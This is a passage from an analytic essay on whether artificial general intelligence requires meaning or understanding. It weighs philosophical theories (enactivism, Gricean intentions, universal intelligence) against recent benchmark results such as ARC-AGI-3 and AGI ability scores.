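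Lean's part in the result is also a problem for Senkevich, who says that only Boolean understanding can guarantee logical reasoning without contradictions. Lean guarantees that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, and it does this by applying rules to the form of the steps. It is a formal system in Haugeland's sense, and its check doesn't depend on anyone taking the symbols to be about quantum computers. So either Lean has Boolean understanding, in which case Boolean understanding is symbol manipulation, or logical guarantees don't require understanding.

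It is less clear whether the proofs required anyone to redefine the space of alternatives. In one sense they didn't. Every proof that Lean can check is a finite string of symbols, and a simple program could list all such strings in order of length until it reached the right one. With 100 different symbols, there are

100¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰

strings that are 100,000 symbols long, so nobody could find a proof of that length by listing. But the alternatives are as definite as the moves in chess. The trouble is that the same is true of every mathematical formula, and Senkevich counts the discovery of a new formula as cognition. In practice, mathematicians narrow the search by inventing concepts that make a proof possible, and this may be what he means by redefining the alternatives. Experts have understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so they can say whether it introduces such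 a concept.

### What a defender could still say

One reply is that the system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was more than a language model. Senkevich expected AGI to combine the associations of a language model with a separate logical component. If the software around the model did the logical work, the result would fit his plan. The system's developers could test whether it did by giving the same model the same problem without that software.

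A defender could also say that Senkevich was describing models that learn only from examples, while developers now also train leading models to solve problems, which may well be why they reason better. But this training is optimisation, since an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to increase its reward. Senkevich says that all approaches to AGI based only on optimisation are "wrong a priori", so the defender would have to give up that claim to keep his claim about models that learn only from examples.

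The best reply is that mathematics is only one field. It has exact definitions and proofs that a machine can check, while much of what people do has neither. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to run a school kitchen. The proofs these systems have produced refute the claim that they can't reason logically about hard problems, but don't show that a system that doesn't operate with meaning could do everything people can.

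A defender might instead conclude that the systems operated with meanings, since they discovered relations that nobody knew about. This follows naturally from Senkevich's definitions, but it removes the contrast between AGI and neural networks that he started with. Also, if success is the only sign that a system operates with meanings, the theory can't predict which systems will succeed.

### Working out what matters

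Other researchers have also expected AI to perform badly without meaning, but for different reasons. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, suggests that the AI systems of the time may have been limited in generality and reliability because they lacked humanlike understanding.

Talevi's master's thesis, *Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems* (2023), explains how meaning could improve performance. Machines have limited time, energy and memory, so they can't consider all their stored knowledge before acting. Talevi treats meaning as a tool for selecting the knowledge relevant to a system's goals. If you are hungry and see an apple, the apple means that you can satisfy your hunger by eating it. Talevi argues that AI systems that don't manage meaning are too unreliable to work with much autonomy in complex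 surroundings. Long tasks with changing conditions would test this claim, but the mathematical proofs don't.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, also identify meaning with relevance, but they think relevance depends on being alive or on something similar. Their approach, enactivism, starts from how living things keep themselves going. A cell's enzymes help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. If either process stopped, the cell would die. Kiverstein and colleagues call a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another in this way, and adaptive if it also adjusts its behaviour to avoid dangers to its survival. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison is both. Food is good for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks, but a computer that stores the word "food" isn't helped or harmed by what it does with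 the word.

Building a machine with a metabolism has proved difficult, so Kiverstein and colleagues look for autonomy in patterns of perceiving and acting that sustain themselves, somewhat as habits do. They suggest modelling these patterns with the free energy principle, according to which organisms act to stay in the states expected of them. Near the end of *The Problem of Meaning*, they acknowledge the objection that a model of an autonomous agent might not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence might lack intelligence.

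They first argue that machines perform poorly in open-ended situations because anything a machine knows might be relevant, and it can't check everything. An organism avoids this problem because its needs already shape what it perceives. But language models are now fairly good at judging what is relevant to a conversation, although they have no needs of this kind. If you ask a model how to make tea and mention that the curtains are on fire, it will address the fire first. The 2024 models that subtracted the small kiwis from a total, even though their size was irrelevant, show that this ability can fail, but not that models lack it.

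An enactivist can reply that the fire matters to you and not to the model, which has learned from people what matters to them. This is plausible, but it changes the claim from one about what an agent needs in order to perform well to one about what counts as an agent. The model might then perform well in every situation and still lack meaning, because nothing would be at stake for it.

### Can meaning itself make a difference?

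Some enactivists have recognised a problem in their own theory. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) agree that things matter to living beings because their existence is precarious, and they doubt that deep neural networks or robots have solved the problem of meaning. But they point out that if life and mind are just physical processes that follow deterministic laws, those processes already settle what an organism will do. It is then hard to see how the *meaning* of food could affect where a bacterium swims.

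Froese and Taguchi want meaning to have effects of its own, so they propose that living things are physically indeterminate even at the scale of whole organisms. If they are right, a deterministic machine could never do what organisms do in quite the same way. Meaning would then be necessary for some kinds of behaviour, but we would have to revise our understanding of nature.

An animal that can't find water has failed at something, unlike a river that runs dry. In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) seeks an account in which the animal's motivation helps produce its behaviour but isn't identified with any process in its brain. He proposes that when an agent's motivations are involved in what it does, its physical state determines its behaviour less. Its neural activity should then be less predictable, which researchers can measure as higher entropy. He interprets evidence linking action and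 consciousness to higher neural entropy as a sign that motivations are involved.

The evidence is open to other interpretations, because a brain doing more complicated things could be less predictable for ordinary physical reasons. These interpretations would be difficult to rule out, since one of the theory's axioms, set out in *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, is that nobody can measure *how* motivations make a difference. Unpredictability also doesn't explain why a thirsty animal goes towards water and not away from it. Froese answers that bursts of arbitrary change can help a complex system organise itself adaptively. But he supports this with computer models of artificial life, and if the bursts help there, a machine can benefit from them too.

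A more modest answer is that "food" describes a pattern in what the bacterium does. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami say in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that the meaning of glucose as something that attracts a bacterium is more than its chemical properties. One could accept that and still deny that the meaning is an additional cause. Being money is also more than a chemical property of a coin, but a vending machine doesn't need indeterminate physics to accept the coin.

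### Feelings and intentions

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) gives a mathematical account of meaning based on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that you mean something by a remark if you intend your listener to believe it, and to do so because they recognise this intention. On this view, a machine needs intentions before it can mean anything.

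Bennett builds intentions out of tasks. A task α is a triple

α = ⟨S, D, M⟩

where S is a set of situations, D is the set of correct decisions, and M is the set of models, or rules that pick out exactly those decisions. For a driver, a red light could be a situation, braking a correct decision, and "stop on red" a model. Bennett treats the whole task as a symbol in Peirce's sense. The light is the sign, and the rule connects it with its effect on the driver.

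An organism acquires many such symbols from experience. It attaches feelings to them, and these feelings produce preferences. Bennett represents the preferences with a function n that assigns each symbol a number. In a new situation, the organism considers the symbols that apply, chooses one with the highest n, and acts on it. The situation means something to the organism if at least one symbol applies. Two organisms can understand each other if they have similar feelings, experiences and preferences, and if each can work out what the other is trying to do.

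Bennett concludes that language models don't mean anything by what they say, because no feelings drive them. He allows that a machine with feelings very different from ours could mean what it said, even if we could never understand it, so his conclusion depends on language models having no feelings at all. Yet he also says that reward functions can simulate feelings for anyone who isn't concerned with conscious experience, and developers do train language models with rewards. Bennett could answer that these rewards only taught the models to imitate human preferences. That may be true, but his definitions don't make clear how imitating a preference differs from having one.

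He wants an AGI to respond to what people mean and to mean what it says. He doesn't claim that a machine needs meaning to be useful, since people can benefit from the meaning they find in a model's answers even if the model intended none.

Bennett makes a separate claim about performance, which concerns what he calls weak representations. The weakness of a symbol is the number of correct decisions it covers, so a weak symbol applies widely. Suppose several mirrors reflect one object from different angles. A system could represent the object once and use that for every reflection, or it could learn a separate symbol for each mirror and have none for a new mirror. Bennett suspects that language models often learn separate symbols in this way. In February 2023, he asked Bing Chat about a little-known person whose jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites. It concluded that several people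 in the area shared the name, each with a different job or hobby.

This part of the theory is testable. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the kind of shared representation that Bennett thought models might fail to learn. His observation that models need far more training data than people do is harder to dismiss, and their solving famous mathematical problems doesn't address it.

### The man inside the chess machine

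In 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a chess master hidden inside. It beat skilled players, reacted to cheating and answered questions in English, French and German by pointing to letters. In the philosophy thesis *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) argues that general intelligence requires this sort of output, but that the output wasn't enough because the intelligence behind it belonged to someone else. Block made the same point about his table of conversations.

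Kyambadde therefore adds self-sufficiency to the definition of general intelligence. He compares a hungry person who sees an apple and eats it with a robot that finds apples and extracts energy from them. The person perceives the problem and wants to solve it. The robot's designers decided what its symbols stand for, what its goal is and how to reach it, so they deserve much of the credit. He thinks we would hesitate to say the robot had human-like intelligence even if it did exactly what the person does.

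Kyambadde argues that qualitative states, such as hunger and the look of an apple, provide this self-sufficiency in people by giving thoughts their meaning and letting people control their own actions. He thinks a machine would need states that can be recognised, differ from one another, continue over time and vary in strength, but that these needn't be conscious experiences. An overheated laptop is in such a state. Plants respond to their surroundings in complex ways without any clear sign of experience, and blind people can learn to "see" through touch or sound, which suggests that the particular feel of a state isn't essential.

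He thinks AGI needs such states mainly because every generally intelligent creature we know of has them, and he says ignoring them would be a gamble. This is a reasonable argument for studying these states, but it doesn't show that AGI needs them. All those creatures also eat, and few people think an AGI must. And if an overheated laptop has states of the right kind, the requirement is too easy to meet to explain why existing machines fall short. The difference must lie in how a machine uses these states to understand the world and control itself.

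Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree. People get their hunger from evolution and many of their goals and methods from parents and teachers. A language model depends on its developers and on the people who wrote its training text, but no one chooses its words for it. If it finds a proof that its developers couldn't have found, it is hard to give them all the credit.

### Functional and phenomenal AGI

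Masi argues that meaning requires conscious experience, and he distinguishes two kinds of AGI. A functional AGI would process information in sophisticated ways and behave just like a being that understands. A phenomenal AGI would also have "semantic awareness", a real understanding of language and data that comes from subjective experience. He reserves the term "general intelligence" for systems with semantic awareness, but acknowledges that most current definitions of AGI don't require experience.

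This makes meaning part of the definition. If a functional AGI behaves just like a phenomenal one, then no task requires semantic awareness, and no proof or conversation could show that a system has it. Masi sometimes suggests otherwise, as when he treats poor reasoning by language models as a sign that they lack understanding. But this is inconsistent with his allowing for a functional AGI, which would lack semantic awareness and still make none of those mistakes.

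He also writes that people now call Searle's strong AI "artificial general intelligence". But strong AI is a claim about what it takes to have a mind, while most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. Searle could accept that someone will build a functional AGI and still reject strong AI.

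## What happens to the notion of general intelligence under each answer?

Senkevich and Masi build meaning into the definition of AGI, but few other researchers do. Most define it by what a system can do or how well it learns. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized it with a 2005 book of research papers. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) admits that the term has no precise, agreed definition. He doesn't think this has to hold up research, since biologists study viruses without a clear definition of life.

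### Reward in every possible environment

The most general definition of intelligence is mathematical. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects experts' definitions and condenses them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. In the paper's simplest example, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. The player is the agent, and the coins and the person tossing them are the environment. The best strategy with fair coins is to always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy.

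The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Simple environments therefore count for much more than complex ones. If there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one would score 0.1. An agent with expected rewards of 0.4 in the simple one and 0.8 in the complex one would score only 0.075, although it did reasonably well in both.

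Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, and hardly anyone would call that the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Also, no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

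Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, Υ, has no term for meaning, and they defend leaving it out. In reply to Searle, they say understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. If it affects performance in any well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers all such situations. If it never affects performance, they aren't sure how anyone could define it. They likewise tell Block that they don't care whether a machine that succeeds everywhere uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

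### Learning new skills efficiently

Skill alone can be a misleading sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to play well may be less intelligent than a person who plays worse after ten games.

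Chollet also designed a test called ARC. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

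AI systems have improved quickly on these tests. The best competition entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 91 percent in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows later scores from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

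| Model | Date | Keeps only its own notes | Also keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the better setup, software stores the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes tripled an earlier model's score.

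Whether these systems learn as efficiently as people depends on whether we count actions, money or training data. In the better setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But that run cost over $17,000, enough to pay for more than 1,300 attempts by human participants. Before its first game, the model had also been trained on far more text than anyone could read. The games are meant to require only basic knowledge that everyone has, which limits this advantage but may not remove it.

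ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, because the games are far simpler than the real world and have fixed rules and goals. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

Chollet's definition doesn't mention meaning either, but the games provide some evidence about it. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. The model's next action depended, through P, on the player's position, so P designated the player in Newell's sense. In 2021 Santoro and colleagues had found little evidence that language models created conventions to reach a goal. GPT-6 Astra did so, although the game had set the goal.

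### Levels and abilities

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI based on how well a system performs a wide range of tasks. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The scale measures only what a system can do, so the researchers left out humanlike understanding and consciousness, which concern how a system works or what it is like to be one.

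*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

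| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is now several generations old, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on these scores.

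Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting every ability equally. A system could get 9 points for speed and none for storing memories, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to adding up the scores, because strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5 would get zero.

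GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing memories. If a lack of meaning were what holds AI back, we would expect models to be worst at comprehension. The large gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups also came from memory, specifically how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep. This evidence is only suggestive, because Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests designed for people, and Mancoridis and colleagues showed that such tests can miss misunderstandings that people don't have.

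### Four views of a school kitchen

Suppose an AI system that can do every cognitive task people can runs a school kitchen. One morning the supplier sends tahini instead of sunflower spread. The system remembers that a new pupil's father mentioned his child's sesame allergy, takes the dish off the menu, explains the change to the cooks and complains to the supplier. Is this system generally intelligent?

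If meaning is part of intelligence, we can't yet say whether the system is intelligent. Masi would ask whether it has conscious experiences, and Senkevich would ask whether it built its own ontology. They could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, but the pupil's safety wouldn't depend on which of them was right.

Other researchers think that a system needs meaning to perform this well. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) call language models' abilities "superficial and brittle" and argue that the models need embodiment, symbol grounding, causal reasoning and memory to reach human-level general intelligence. On this prerequisite view, the kitchen system must already operate with meaning, because a system without it would eventually serve the tahini. Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish AGI from strong AI, which would also have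 subjective experiences. But they also describe "embodied sentience", the ability to have such experiences, as essential for general intelligence, which makes the distinction hard to maintain.

A third view is that the system's performance is evidence that it operates with meaning. Suppose you initially think there is a 20 percent chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a system with meaning is ten times as likely to handle the morning well as one without. Seeing the system handle it well should raise your odds to 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. But if you think a system without meaning would be just as likely to handle it well, your odds should stay at 1 to 4. So performance is evidence of meaning only for people who think meaning makes good performance more likely, which the hollow shell claim denies.

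*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes the connection between performance and meaning tighter. It measures the intelligence of a system by

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C is the length of the system's full description. I falls towards zero for an ever larger table of answers, such as Block's, and grows without limit for a general method. Since the paper identifies meaning with an arrangement of operations that gives correct outputs, a system that succeeds in this way is certain to have meaning. But this certainty comes from the definition of meaning, and Searle would reject that definition.

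Finally, Legg and Hutter and the DeepMind researchers treat meaning as irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent. For them, the kitchen system is generally intelligent because of what it can do. They can agree it is worth asking whether "sesame" means anything to the system, perhaps for moral reasons, but the answer wouldn't change their verdict.

| View of meaning | Is the kitchen system generally intelligent? | Does it operate with meaning? | Is there a limit to what systems without meaning can do? |
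|---|---|---|---|
| Part of intelligence | Only if it operates with meaning | Performance doesn't settle it | No limit predicted |
| Needed for the performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shown by the performance | Yes | Probably | No limit predicted |
| Irrelevant | Yes | Left open | No limit predicted |

Only the prerequisite view predicts a ceiling on capability, so progress in AI can test it more directly than the other views. Goertzel made such a prediction in 2023, arguing that language models were limited to the kinds of task that people had already demonstrated on the internet, and that gradual improvements wouldn't take them to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power. He traced many of their weaknesses, including "minimal symbol grounding", to their basic design.

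The mathematical proofs of November 2026 and the results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against such a narrow limit. They don't fully refute Goertzel, whose claim excluded systems with radically new designs and systems in which a language model is only one of many components. They also don't show that AI can now do everything people can.

A defender of the prerequisite view could also say that the newer models succeed because training on practical tasks has given their internal states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory partly supports this. But to make a prediction, the defender has to say beforehand which systems lack meaning and what they will fail to do.

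### Which disagreements are about facts?

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts is to restate it without the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree. Two biologists may agree on how a virus reproduces, mutates and infects cells but disagree about whether it is alive, and no further fact about the virus would settle that question.

Masi and Legg could be in the same position over the kitchen system. If they agreed on everything it could do and that it had no conscious experiences, Masi would still refuse to call it an AGI and Legg would accept it as one. They would be disagreeing about the meaning of "AGI", since they would expect the system to do the same things.

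The prerequisite view makes a factual claim that we can state without the word "intelligence". One example is the prediction that no system trained only on text will ever run a kitchen safely. Whether such a system is conscious also seems to be a question of fact, even if no one could ever answer it by watching the system work.

The view that performance is evidence of meaning involves both a factual question and a question of definition. The factual question is how much more often systems with meaning succeed than systems without it, and we can't answer it until we decide what counts as meaning. A text-only model may have some meaning if conceptual role is enough, but it has none if Harnad is right that a system must be able to recognise and handle the things its words refer to.

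*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore proposes agreeing on a definition of AGI before judging whether a system meets it. It credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing their ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones a model lacks, but criticizes them for not specifying whether a model may rely on people to prompt it. Such details can matter a great deal, as the two ARC-AGI-3 setups show.

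### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they define it as strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, and they don't require a body or a human way of thinking. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice without being considered less intelligent for it.

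Chen and colleagues distinguish three tiers of evidence. The lowest is roughly what it takes to pass a Turing test. The next includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now some evidence for the third as well.

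Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models only recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that current models do solve new problems. This is a good reply to the prediction of failure, and it has become stronger since they made it. It doesn't answer the charge that models lack understanding, because a critic can drop the prediction and keep the charge, moving from the poor substitute claim to the hollow shell claim.

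Chen and colleagues would also have to concede that the models they had in mind lacked some abilities that almost every adult has. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, and in the spring of 2026 leading models failed almost completely at games that members of the public could solve. In defence, they could cite Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on intelligence tests. He was surely intelligent, but he could never live on his own again. His case supports calling a system with a serious gap intelligent, but not saying that it can do whatever people can.

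Emily Bender, who devised the octopus thought experiment with Koller, objects to the terms of the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it has been a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy and his colleagues used it to win funding for a varied list of projects. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender says these are separate systems built for separate purposes, and that giving them one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

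She also thinks that "intelligence" is ill-defined even for people, and that the concept rests on race science and on the idea that a single number can represent someone's cognitive abilities. She adds that AI researchers have too readily accepted a large dataset, such as ImageNet's huge collection of labelled pictures, or a varied set of tasks as a substitute for generality. ARC Prize is more careful on this point, since it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Chen and colleagues are more vulnerable to her criticism, because olympiads and PhD-level problems are a narrow sample of what people do. They would have to concede that someone who chose different tasks could reach a different verdict.

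Bender would have to concede that a system could be general even if the label applied to it is loose. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and oil tankers, but we can still ask whether a particular vehicle can cross a desert. A protein predictor and a chess program are separate systems, but a single language model can now translate, write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Bender and Chen could test whether one system could also run the school kitchen, even if they disagreed about what to call the result.
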